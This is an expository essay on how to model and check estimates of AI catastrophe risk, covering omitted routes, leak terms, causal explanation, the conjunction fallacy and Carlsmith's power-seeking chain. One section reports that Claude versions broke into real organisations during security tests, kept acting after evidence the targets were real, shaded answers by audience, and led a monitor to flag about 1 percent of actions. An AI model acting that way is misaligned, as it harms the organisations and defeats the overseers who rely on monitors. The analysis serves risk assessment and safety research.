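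The modellers first favour combinations that have been common in the past and drop unrealistic ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence target. Then they look for scenarios in which AI would matter most, because it gives attackers a skill they lacked, lets them attack far more often, or makes a new kind of attack possible. Cybersecurity experts check the choices. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that this approach has so far produced nine cyber risk models. These cover under 2 percent of the 560 possible combinations, so whether the omissions are acceptable depends heavily on how well the nine represent the rest.

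Murray and colleagues propose comparing such a model with a limit on total risk by working out how the scenario relates to its wider category and translating the limit to match. This step is easy to get wrong. Suppose the modellers in the release example reached their 1.5 percent for infrastructure attacks by studying one scenario, a criminal attack on a power grid. They estimated its risk at 0.3 percent a year and judged that it accounted for a fifth of the category's risk. With the same 0.3 percent estimate, if the scenario really accounts for a tenth, infrastructure attacks come to 3 percent and the total for all three routes to about 4.5 percent. If it accounts for a fifteenth, the total is nearly 6 percent, which is over the board's limit.

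The short list of attacks isn't a random sample, so we can't calculate how far it is likely to differ from the full range of attacks, as a pollster could with a random sample of a population. Murray and colleagues admit that their selection favours historically common scenarios. Experts have suggested very different scenarios, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with AI worms, where the attacker, the target and the method are all new. Murray and colleagues think the bias may be justified because novel attacks probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

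That is plausible for financial losses, many of which come from familiar crimes such as ransomware. It is much less plausible for catastrophes, because a cyberattack that killed more than 50 people would be rare. The defence also holds for only 12 months, so anyone who reuses the short list later has to make the case again.

Murray and colleagues wanted a single figure for total risk, but they found that experts could credibly estimate only very detailed scenarios, so they gave up some breadth for that detail. The board would need much more evidence before treating their short list of scenarios as a measure of everything that could go wrong.

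### Searching for what is missing

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) make the opposite choice and put breadth before depth, because they would rather have a mediocre answer to the right question than answer the wrong one excellently.

They accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, so their procedure has an assessor examine four things: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of risky fields such as biology, its affordances (the inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act, such as internet access), and the areas of life where it could cause harm. Each of the four is divided into groups and then into individual aspects, with examples of hazards underneath.

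For each aspect, the assessor asks what harm would become possible if that aspect reached its highest plausible level while the others stayed fixed. The assessor considers incompetence as well as competence, since a system might plan expertly but misunderstand a safety rule. The assessor also traces events forwards from an ability to its consequences, and backwards from a disaster to the abilities it would require. Modellers who had considered only criminals, terrorists and an escaping system could identify theft as a risk this way, because affordances include unintended points of access.

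More thorough versions of the procedure also examine pairs of aspects. A hypothetical system with 50 aspects would have 1,225 pairs to examine, and 19,600 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest drawing on lists of known and imagined threats, and don't ask assessors to go through the larger groups one by one. Even so, Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios "potentially overwhelming".

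The criticism is fair, and the procedure has no firm stopping point. The number of hazards needed depends on the aspect, the setting and the information available, and assessors write down their reasons before moving on. A reviewer can at least dispute those reasons, which is impossible when a modeller picks three routes without explaining why.

A broad search can also leave the board's question about total risk unanswered. In the scoring tool that Wisakanto and colleagues built, the overall result is the highest risk level of any scenario. They chose the maximum because an average could hide a severe risk. But if there are a hundred independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 0.1 percent chance in a given year, the maximum is 0.1 percent, while the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 9.5 percent. The tool also prints a table counting the scenarios at each level of severity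 and likelihood, so a careful reader could notice the hundred routes and calculate the total.

Experts who reviewed the procedure liked how it breaks up complex scenarios and traces them in both directions. That is some evidence that it is usable, but Wisakanto and colleagues have left it to future work to study how many hazards it finds. Ziosi and colleagues relay a warning that lists of risk types can look misleadingly complete when no data support them. Databases of past AI incidents don't solve this problem, because many rely on voluntary reports and may favour the events that attracted most attention.

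### Omissions that would change the decision

An assessor who finds a hundred routes can't model them all in detail. On the adequacy view, the assessor can omit a route if including it, at any probability the evidence allows, wouldn't change the board's choice. The three routes in the release model total about 3 percent, and the limit is 5 percent, so a route whose probability can't exceed 0.1 percent looks safe to omit.

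The modellers can safely drop one such route. But 22 of them together would push the total over 5 percent, so the modellers have to test the combined effect of everything they have discarded.

Omitted routes are harder to detect when they interact. Suppose society could survive either a long failure of the payment system or a collapse of trust in official information, but the two together would lead to deadly disorder, and the chance of this combination is 2.5 percent a year. A modeller who adds either problem alone sees no change in the 3 percent total, while adding both raises it to about 5.4 percent.

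A model can omit a whole class of catastrophes in this way. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't reverse. Climate change has a similar pattern, in that many minor emissions add up to a large effect.

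Some definitions rule out accumulative catastrophes from the start. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who reserves the word "catastrophe" for a "single decisive event" and excludes combinations of events that are bad in sum. Much of the literature also leaves them out, because it treats extinction separately from misinformation, surveillance and job losses and seldom studies how these harms might lead to it.

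Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a thought experiment set in 2040. In it, AI-generated fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Small laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Mass surveillance has spread to democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might be able to manage any one of these problems alone, but each reduces its ability to cope with the others.

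Kasirzadeh gives no probability for the scenario and does not try to set the point at which accumulated damage becomes irreversible. The scenario gives a modeller a reason to look for this kind of route, but very little help in estimating one.

The release modellers could also easily discard the build-up of disruptions. No single disruption is catastrophic, there is no historical case, and most of the build-up would come after the board's 12 months. Leaving it out may be correct for the board's question. But every developer can reason the same way every year, and if 30 companies each correctly conclude that their own contribution is negligible, nobody has assessed the total. The omission is acceptable in the board's model if someone else, such as a regulator, is modelling the build-up across companies over a longer period.

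The systematic search does better on this point than the short list of familiar attacks. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to consider how small harms accumulate. In one of their examples, an AI system makes slightly biased diagnoses, other healthcare providers adopt similar systems, and medical practice comes to rely on them. This creates a public health problem for a vulnerable group, although no single diagnosis would have appeared in a model of catastrophes.

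### How finely to divide the steps

Modellers also leave things out within a scenario when they break it into steps. Murray and colleagues make a good case for dividing scenarios into many narrow steps. An expert can answer a narrow question more easily than one that combines many factors. A detailed model also shows which step is hardest for the attacker, and so where a safeguard would help most. Narrow steps are also easier to match with tests of AI systems, which usually measure narrow skills.

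The cost is that the modeller has to name the ways in which a step can happen and will miss some. In the invented attack on a city's water supply, each attempt had a 0.2 chance of getting into the network. Suppose that figure came from experts who were thinking of any method at all. A modeller now divides the step into phishing, at 0.1, and unpatched software, at 0.05. Either is enough, so the chance that at least one works is

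1 − (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.05) = 0.145

Although the attackers are as capable as before, the expected loss falls from $10 million a year to $7.25 million because the modeller has dropped stolen passwords and every other method the experts had allowed for.

Unnecessary steps lower the estimate too. If the modeller adds a step in which the attackers secretly copy the utility's files, with a probability of 0.5, the estimated probability of success halves, even though the attackers don't need the files to shut off the water. And if experts picture different attacks when they answer questions about separate steps, the combined estimate may not correspond to any possible attack.

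Murray and colleagues use several rules of thumb to divide an attack into steps. They keep dividing until an expert could estimate each step and the model shows every way AI might affect it. They leave out steps the attacker doesn't need, steps that would count the same failure twice, and steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different path. They don't divide a step if choosing its parts would introduce more error than asking about the whole. This typically happens when there are data on how often the step succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

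For catastrophes there are often no such data, and the modeller can't be sure which case of the last rule applies to a step. Asking the experts about the whole step as well as its parts is an easy precaution. The gap between 0.2 and 0.145 is then a rough measure of what was lost by dividing the step.

### Putting a number on what is missing

A modeller can close that gap without naming the missing methods. A leak term stands for all of them together:

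1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.05) = 0.2

A leak of about 0.064 restores the experts' figure.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that leak terms are important and don't claim to have included every path to success, but they set the terms to zero "for the sake of simplicity". Zero is still an estimate, and it assumes that the unlisted paths never work. They also use zero where an attacker must complete every step. A leak term there would allow for people who succeed without a supposedly necessary step, such as the utility's own employees, who don't need to break in. In a release decision, a leak of zero makes the system look safer than it is.

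The release model needs a leak term for whole routes. If L is the combined yearly probability of catastrophe from all the omitted routes, and they are independent of the three known ones, the total reaches the board's limit when

1 − (1 − L) × 0.985 × 0.99 × 0.995 = 0.05

This gives an L of about 2.1 percent, and a single omitted route could account for most of it. For example, theft of the system, at 1.5 percent, would raise the total to about 4.4 percent. Another omitted route at 0.7 percent would then raise it above 5 percent.

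The board also needs a reason to believe that the true value of L is below the break-even value. Kaplan and Garrick would have looked at the record of scenarios that had not happened. If L were 2.1 percent a year for each system like this one, comparable systems would have to run for a combined total of about 140 years before the chance of seeing no such catastrophe fell to 5 percent. Ten comparable systems that have each run for two years supply only 20. By the same 5 percent standard, 20 years without a catastrophe rules out only values of L above about 14 percent.

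The size of the leak term therefore rests mostly on judgment. Modellers can reduce the guesswork by setting a cautious upper estimate for each omitted route they know about, so that they have to guess only about the unknown routes.

The EU's Code of Practice requires a safety margin instead. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin has to allow for later improvements in the system, limitations of the assessment, and safeguards that people bypass or switch off. With a limit of 5 percent, a margin of 2 percentage points would affect the decision in much the same way as a leak term of 2 percent. The leak term is easier to check because it covers only missing routes. A single margin can look generous even when the developer is relying on the same 2 points to cover weak tests, failed safeguards and missing routes.

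### What a list of omissions should record

Wisakanto and colleagues want a record, for every route they assess, of the main assumptions, the quality of the evidence, the known uncertainties, and how much the result would change if a critical assumption changed. Ziosi and colleagues want a risk register to also show its scope, the methods used to identify risks, and the changes between versions.

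Omitted routes need a similar record. It should give the reason for each omission, a cautious upper figure for its probability, any other omissions it might combine with, and the evidence that would bring it back into the model. If the modellers are leaving a route to someone else, the record should name them. For the release model, part of the list might look like this, with invented figures:

| Omitted route | Reason for the omission | Upper figure for the year | What would bring it back |
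|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile government steals the system | The modellers considered only misuse by customers and escape | 1.5% | Any sign that the company's security is weaker than it believed |
| AI agents attack a new kind of target, such as self-driving cars | No past cases to estimate from | 0.5% | A successful attack, in a test or in the world |
| Small disruptions build up and weaken society | Most of the effect comes after 12 months | None; left to the regulator | A regulator that isn't modelling it |
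| Routes nobody has named | Unknown | 0.4% | A second team finds a route that the first one missed |

The three figures combine to about 2.4 percent, which is above the break-even value and raises the total to 5.3 percent. The board therefore can't use this model to justify a public release. Theft is the largest item on the list and the best one to investigate. If security testers found good evidence that theft adds no more than 0.5 percent, the total would fall to about 4.3 percent. The figure for unnamed routes has the least support, and if it were three times as large, the total would be over the limit again.

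## Checking whether the model explains how a catastrophe would happen

Suppose two teams tell the safety board that criminals have a 1.5 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe by attacking critical infrastructure. One team believes that most criminals lack the skill, while the other believes that many have it but are afraid of arrest. If skill is the obstacle, an AI system that supplies it could raise the risk a great deal, and the board should restrict the help the system gives with hacking. If fear is the obstacle, it matters more whether the company can identify its customers. The board can't choose between these measures using the 1.5 percent estimate alone.

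The board needs an explanation. An explanation identifies the factors that affect the outcome, so people can use it to work out what would happen if one of them changed. The board was already relying on one when it assumed that identity checks would halve the risk of an infrastructure attack.

### Factors that make a difference

The philosopher James Woodward based his account of causal explanation on such changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes his view that a factor C causes an outcome E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention is a change to C that can affect E only through C, as in a randomised experiment. A good explanation therefore answers what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". For example, if a man takes birth control pills, we can correctly predict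 from this that he won't get pregnant, but the pills don't explain why, because he wouldn't have got pregnant without them either.

A risk model can also make accurate predictions without explaining what causes the risk. Suppose that AI systems with high scores on a hacking test have so far been the most useful to criminals. A company could lower its system's score by deleting the test's exercises from the training data, so that the system no longer remembered the answers. The system would be just as useful to criminals, but a model that treated the score as a cause of the risk would show the risk falling.

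A causal relation can also be real but hold only within limits. A spring's pull is proportional to how far it stretches, until it stretches too far and breaks. In Woodward's terms, the relation is invariant under some interventions but not others. A company might find that doubling its moderators halves misuse by human customers, but it shouldn't expect the same result against software that opens ten thousand accounts overnight.

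Strevens (2011) argues in *Depth* that an explanation should include the causes that make a difference to whether something happens and leave out those that affect only how it happens. To find the causes that matter, he starts from a full causal story and removes or weakens each part, as long as what remains still guarantees the event or makes it very likely. For example, an explanation of why a window broke should include the brick that hit it but not the exact pattern of the cracks.

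This rule needs adjusting for catastrophes. A model that gives an event a 1.5 percent chance can't explain the event in Strevens's sense, because it doesn't make the event likely. But it can explain why the risk is 1.5 percent rather than 0.1 percent, and the modeller can then drop any detail that barely changes the figure. Woodward's account fits more easily because it already allows for causes that only change a probability. Critics object that it always favours the most detailed explanation, since more detail answers more questions about what could have been different. But a board choosing among three options mostly needs answers about the things it could change.

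### Explaining with a distorted model

Risk models contain falsehoods as well as gaps. Strevens thinks a falsehood is harmless if it concerns something that makes no difference to what is being explained. The standard explanation of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, assumes that molecules are infinitely small and never collide. Real molecules do collide, but the gas would obey the law either way. Assuming no collisions helps readers because it shows them that collisions are unimportant here.

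An evaluator can test a simplification by correcting it and seeing whether the answer changes. The invented model of attacks on a city's water supply treats all 20 criminal groups as equally skilled. If the average skill is right and the groups attack equally often, this doesn't change the expected number of successful attacks. But the model can't show what would happen if AI brought the weakest groups up to the level of the strongest, because it leaves out the differences in skill between them.

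Some philosophers think this test demands too much. Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, argues that many good models can't be divided into an accurate part that explains and a false part that doesn't matter. In one model of fluids, point particles move along a hexagonal grid in only six directions and turn by a fixed rule when they meet. No real fluid is like this, yet physicists use the model to explain how fluids flow. They also often treat the number of particles as infinite to explain the sharp change when a liquid becomes a gas. The mathematics doesn't produce that sharp change with a finite number, so correcting the false assumption would remove the explanation.

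Rice justifies such models by universality, the fact that physically very different systems can behave alike on a large scale. Physicists have a mathematical technique for showing which details stop mattering at that scale, which gives them grounds to trust a model that gets those details wrong.

Modellers of AI catastrophe have no comparable technique. The toy model in which a shared catastrophe deters no AI developer can't be defended by saying that the details of real companies don't matter, because what each developer believes about the effect of its own restraint does matter. A defender who appeals to universality needs evidence that very different races between rivals turn out the same way.

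### How it could happen and how it probably would

A modeller can explain how a catastrophe could happen by describing one route on which every step is possible. Explaining how it probably would happen also requires showing that the steps are likely and that other routes are less likely.

The weaker kind of explanation is enough to justify an investigation. If an engineer describes a way for the AI system to get out of its test environment, the company should check for the gap, and close it if that is easy, without waiting for a probability estimate. The board can add the route to its list of omissions. It shouldn't withhold the system for a year on this basis alone, because someone can describe a possible disaster for almost any system, and the same reasoning would block almost every release. The board needs to know roughly how likely the disaster is before it can compare the risk with its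 limit.

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman made a similar distinction in 1983. They thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination, establishing that an outcome is feasible, and setting bounds on its probability. But they warned that using scenarios as the main way to estimate a probability can be "highly misleading".

### Why detail persuades

Their main evidence was the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. The probability of A and B is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A, so it can never exceed the probability of A. Adding a detail to a story therefore can't make it more probable.

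In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. Students also made the mistake of rating the more specific event as more likely when asked about a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people. They estimated a 2.2 percent chance of such a flood anywhere in North America and a 3.1 percent chance of one caused by an earthquake in California.

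*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay that applies the result to futurists' predictions, points out that each group saw only one of the statements about diplomatic relations. If people had seen both, they might have taken the shorter one to mean a suspension without an invasion, which would have made their answers reasonable.

The experiment doesn't show which figure was wrong. Reading about the invasion may have reminded analysts of a plausible cause that the other group had overlooked, in which case 0.14 percent was too low. Using a scenario this way is legitimate if the forecaster then makes the estimate for the outcome alone at least as high as the estimate for the scenario. After reading a page about a resentful engineer who sells a hostile government access to the company's computers, the board might conclude that theft is more likely than 1.5 percent, though the engineer is only one of the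 ways a thief could get the system.

Scenarios also make an outcome seem more likely when it follows from a series of likely steps than when it can happen in many unlikely ways, as the failure of a careful plan can. This bias can hide danger as well as exaggerate it. For example, a developer may explain that its filters will stop most criminals, its monitors will notice the rest, and its staff will close their accounts. This is also a detailed scenario, and it could fail at any step for dozens of reasons, each improbable.

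In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 65 percent of students estimated that a higher percentage of men were over 55 and had had a heart attack than had had a heart attack at any age. The share making this error fell to 25 percent when the question was about numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11 percent among students who also estimated beforehand how many of the men were over 55. An evaluator could first ask experts how many of 1,000 similar releases would end in a catastrophe of any kind, then how many would end in the one described.

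### Questions to put to the story

Each link in a causal story needs its own support, such as a test, a past case or a known mechanism. In a story about a biological weapon, for example, tests might show that an AI system gives sound laboratory advice, but nobody has checked whether a novice could carry it out. Good evidence about the advice then makes the whole story look better supported than it is. Arguments about power-seeking AI are especially prone to this problem because they depend on a long chain of premises.

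The evaluator should also look for what would prevent the catastrophe in the model. If disaster follows whatever anyone does, the danger may be unusually hard to prevent, or the modeller may have overlooked the defences against it.

The model also has to explain why no catastrophe has happened so far. Suppose a modeller claims that 40 groups a year try to build a biological weapon and that each has a 5 percent chance of killing more than 50 people. That implies an average of two catastrophes a year. The chance of none in five years would be 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500, so either the numbers are wrong or the model leaves something out. Murray and colleagues similarly note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk.

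The modeller might reply that AI has only just removed the obstacle. This is a fair answer if the modeller can name the obstacle and show that it used to stop people. Otherwise, the modeller could use the same reply to defend the model for as long as no catastrophe happened.

An explanation also shouldn't fit the opposite outcome equally well. A modeller might say that AI has made criminals more capable if cyberattacks rise after a release, and that it has made them choosier about their targets if attacks fall. Neither result supports the claim that AI is helping criminals unless the modeller said beforehand which one to expect.

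### The expensive steps of a cyberattack

An explanation of misuse can identify the money, time or skill that now limits attacks. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, argue that the main danger of advanced AI in hacking is that it could make steps that used to be expensive, slow or highly skilled much cheaper, faster or easier. These barriers have largely kept complex attacks in the hands of well-funded groups, which is partly why there have been so few such attacks.

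To find the resource-intensive steps, the Google DeepMind researchers chose 13 attacks from 2010 onwards that had exceptionally high impact. They asked ten of Google's security experts what a hacker of average skill by Google's standards would need to repeat each phase without AI. They called a phase a bottleneck if it used at least 10 percent of the attack's total resources. Preparing the malicious software and other tools was a bottleneck in nine of the attacks and took about 36 percent of the resources on average. Researching the target was a bottleneck in seven and took about 19 percent.

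These figures, unlike a general hacking score, can be used to estimate how many more attacks would be possible if AI removed the resources needed for one phase. If that phase takes 36 percent of the total, an attacker with the same resources could carry out about 1.6 times as many attacks. Installing the software on the victim's machines took only about 3 percent on average, so removing that would allow about 1.03 times as many. Defenders can use the same figures to decide which phases would be most useful to make harder.

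This arithmetic applies to attackers who could already do the work. Someone who couldn't have prepared the tools at any price gains much more than a 36 percent saving. We can't tell from the survey how many such people there are, because the experts priced the labour of a skilled Google employee. Murray and colleagues prefer to estimate the likelihood of success at each step, and suspect that this measure will apply better to other kinds of risk. It captures the gain to a novice who goes from certain failure to a fair chance, though cost better captures the gain to an expert who already succeeds and can now attack more often.

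Another problem is that Rodriguez and colleagues studied attacks that succeeded, so the phases they identified are demanding ones that attackers managed to complete. The phases that stop most people altogether could be different.

The researchers also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an AI system from early 2025, on 50 private exercises linked to the bottlenecks, and it solved 11. That result is now dated, but the pattern is still informative. The system succeeded 40 percent of the time at tasks such as avoiding detection, but only about 6 percent of the time at exploiting software flaws. Existing tests concentrated on exploiting flaws, so an evaluator who relied on them would have looked mainly at the phase where this system was weakest.

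### Recklessness or power-seeking

When an AI system acts against its developers' intentions (misalignment), part of the cause lies inside the system and is harder to observe. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which versions of its AI system Claude entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet accessible.

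In July the company described the three incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe that its targets were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation because it decided it had relied too heavily on what the systems wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a system interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

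The experiments behind this change resemble Woodward's interventions. Researchers edited the evidence the system saw at one point in the record of an incident, then let it continue from there many times. If the system had intruded because it believed it was in a simulation, evidence against that belief should have made intrusions rarer. With such evidence, Claude Mythos 5, the system in the most serious incident, wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent. But it still took actions outside the exercise in about 45 percent of runs, the same as before. It stopped following its original plan only when it saw an unambiguous statement that the target was real, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

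A similar-looking incident had a different explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was forbidden cut the share of runs in which the model engaged with the target from about 69 percent to 23 percent, and a direct instruction cut it to zero.

Power-seeking is a more alarming explanation than recklessness. A power-seeking system gathers access, money or allies because they would help with almost any goal. Either trait could lead to a break-in, so the break-in alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The two explanations do predict different behavior in other circumstances.

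| Circumstance | If the system is reckless | If the system seeks power | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can end an impossible task without penalty | It usually stops | It carries on or keeps the access it has gained | One system always quit when it got this option just after losing its target, but quit only 40% of the time at a later point |
| It gets a reminder of the task's limits | It stops, but may drift back | It obeys only while disobedience would cost it something | Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time right after a reminder and 40% of the time when the reminder was three turns old |
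| It leaves evidence of what it did | It doesn't bother to hide it | It hides it | No attempt to hide evidence |
| It gains access to new systems | It uses them for the task | It also uses them for other ends, perhaps with other AI systems | No sign of other goals or of coordination |

Recklessness explains these incidents better than power-seeking does. Mythos 5 did look briefly for money, but it did so to pay for something its plan required. A system can gather resources for a narrow task, so what it does with them after the task ends is a better test of power-seeking.

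Some of the evidence is less clear. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27 percent of its answers when researchers told it the answer was private, and in 13 percent otherwise, a small sign that it adjusted its answers depending on who would read them. The edited records also contained earlier harmful actions, which may have encouraged more of them. Anthropic was investigating its own products, though it has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate separately.

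The incidents don't support the theory that a clever power-seeking system would act recklessly in the open to disguise its aims, because someone who holds that theory would presumably have counted concealment as evidence of power-seeking too. But the incidents don't rule out power-seeking in other systems or in later ones.

The choice of explanation affects what the board should do about its third route to catastrophe, in which the system escapes its operators' control. If the problem is recklessness, the danger is greatest when a system faces an impossible task, weak barriers and no way to give up. The board can ask for isolated test environments and a way for the system to abandon a task. Training can also help. Anthropic gave one version of Mythos 5 more practice in respecting boundaries, including tasks where the right response was to accept failure. That version averaged 2.8 on a scale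 of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released version. If the problem is power-seeking, these measures are less reassuring, because the system would have reason to behave well in training and wait for a better opportunity.

The incidents show that an AI system can break into real organisations without anyone asking it to attack them, but they don't provide a probability for the board's model. In a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, and two newer versions of Claude did so in about a third. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour in those runs, and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use. The board's invented figure of 0.5 percent a year depends on that unknown frequency.

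Recklessness can also defeat safeguards. When researchers ran one of the company's AI monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1 percent of the system's actions, because the system's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When they removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent. A risk model in which monitors fail only when a system tries to deceive them would leave out this kind of failure.

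## Testing how the steps are put together

A risk model can have good evidence for every step and still give the wrong total, because the total also depends on how the modeller has joined the steps. If a catastrophe needs all six of a set of events, the modeller multiplies their probabilities, but if any one of them is enough, the same probabilities give a far higher total. The order of events also matters, as does anything that makes several of them likely at once.

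### Six premises about power-seeking AI

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, split one route to existential catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability. An existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. The route starts with AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

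All six premises concern the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product | Why it might be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | AI progress could be slower |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Collections of specialised systems might do the same work |
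| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | Training and testing might remove most of the problem |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Smaller accidents might prompt people to act first |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | People might regain control after the first disasters |
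| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | The AI systems might create a good future |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent. He thought he would probably add one or two percentage points for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises. Readers who are sure that someone will build APS systems before 2070 can replace the 65 percent with 100 percent, which gives 7.9 percent.

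In May 2022 he added a note putting his estimate at over 10 percent, without new figures for the premises. Raising each of the first five by 10 percentage points would give 12 percent and change only the model's parameters. But he could also have kept all six figures and added 5 points for routes outside the chain, which would change the model's structure. A reader who sees only the new total can't tell which change he made.

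### Whether the chain makes catastrophe look unlikely

Soares (2021), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, agreed in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the risk was at least 5 percent but called that figure "much too low". Soares objects partly to the structure of the argument. In Carlsmith's model, humanity is safe unless six things all go wrong, but Soares thinks catastrophe is the default and several things have to go right to avoid it. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page for people who study these risks, calls Carlsmith's model conjunctive, because every condition must hold for a catastrophe to happen, and Soares's disjunctive, because any one of several conditions can cause one.

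A forecaster who gives every event a moderately high probability will get very different results depending on whether catastrophe or survival requires all of them. If she puts each of six events at 80 percent, the probability of catastrophe is 26 percent when catastrophe requires all six and 74 percent when survival does.

Reversing the argument doesn't show which version is right, however. If a catastrophe on this route really does need all six of Carlsmith's premises, then the failure of any one prevents it, whichever way the argument is written. Soares has to show that some premises aren't necessary, or that making one of them false takes several successes. The second is plausibly true of premise 5, because to stop the first disasters from growing, people might have to notice the problem, agree on a response and carry it out in time. If each step had an 80 percent chance of success, an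 invented figure, the chance of managing all three would be 51 percent. Premise 5 would then have a probability of 49 percent instead of 40, and Carlsmith's total would rise to 6.3 percent. Soares gave no probabilities for his own conditions, so nobody can do the same arithmetic for his model.

A related charge is that splitting an event into many stages and multiplying their probabilities makes almost anything look improbable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". Carlsmith discusses three ways it could happen.

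Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can make a catastrophe look less likely than it is, for three reasons. First, people dislike giving very high probabilities. If a forecaster never goes above 90 percent, ten premises that are all certain get a combined probability of 35 percent, and twenty get 12 percent. Second, people find it hard to assume the earlier premises are true and update on them, so they treat the premises as less related than they are. Third, the catastrophe might happen even if some premises are false.

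Carlsmith first responded by rewriting the argument with only three premises, to which he assigned probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent. Their product is 4.6 percent, close to his original figure. He also wrote versions about how humanity avoids the catastrophe, and their results matched. This agreement is weak evidence, because he deliberately made the versions consistent and admitted he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

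His other replies are better. Some events do need many conditions, and a forecaster who gives a single overall probability may forget several of them. Evidence that one method is biased also doesn't show that another is less biased. Experiments on the conjunction fallacy support him, since people who judged a detailed story as a whole rated it too likely, which is the opposite mistake.

Carlsmith concedes that there are other routes to catastrophe and calls his estimate a lower bound. For example, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. But he says he would be far less worried if he learned that one of the premises was false, so he doesn't expect these routes to add much risk. Soares thinks they do add a lot. Rearranging the premises can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what could happen in the world.

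### Alignment and catastrophe in a race

Carlsmith's chain sets a deadline but doesn't date the steps before it. Researchers might solve alignment, the problem of building AI systems that don't act against their developers' intentions, at any point before the deadline. If they did so before the catastrophe, they could prevent it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the hazard rate for an AI catastrophe is 2 percent a year. Over 30 years the probability is 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45 percent. Now suppose that researchers also solve alignment at a rate of 4 percent a year, and that a solution ends the danger for good. The probability that one of the two events happens within 30 years is about 83 percent, and catastrophe comes first in a third of those cases because it accounts for 2 percentage points of the combined 6 percent yearly rate. The probability of catastrophe therefore falls to about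 28 percent, although the yearly danger before a solution is unchanged.

A modeller from health economics tested this idea in 2023, in an entry to an Open Philanthropy essay contest. The modeller had surveyed people interested in AI risk the year before. Their average answers, put through a chain like Carlsmith's, gave a 9.8 percent chance that an out-of-control AI would cause a catastrophe, assuming that someone builds advanced AI before 2070. The modeller then added two events that could happen first: a solution to alignment, and a catastrophe with another cause, such as nuclear war or a lasting totalitarian government. A simulation drew dates from the survey thousands of times and recorded which event came first. The probabilities of the steps stayed at their averages, so only the timing could change the result. The estimate fell by about a third, to 6.7 percent.

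The drop comes from the spread of the dates. The median respondent expected a catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution to alignment in 2060. In a model that uses only those medians, the solution always comes too late. But about a fifth of the respondents expected alignment to be solved first, and drawing dates from the whole survey includes their answers. Moving the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 also lowered the risk, by roughly half, because researchers had longer to find a solution.

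Much of the probability moved to other disasters, such as nuclear war, that happen first and prevent an AI catastrophe, so the result doesn't mean that the world is 3.1 percentage points safer.

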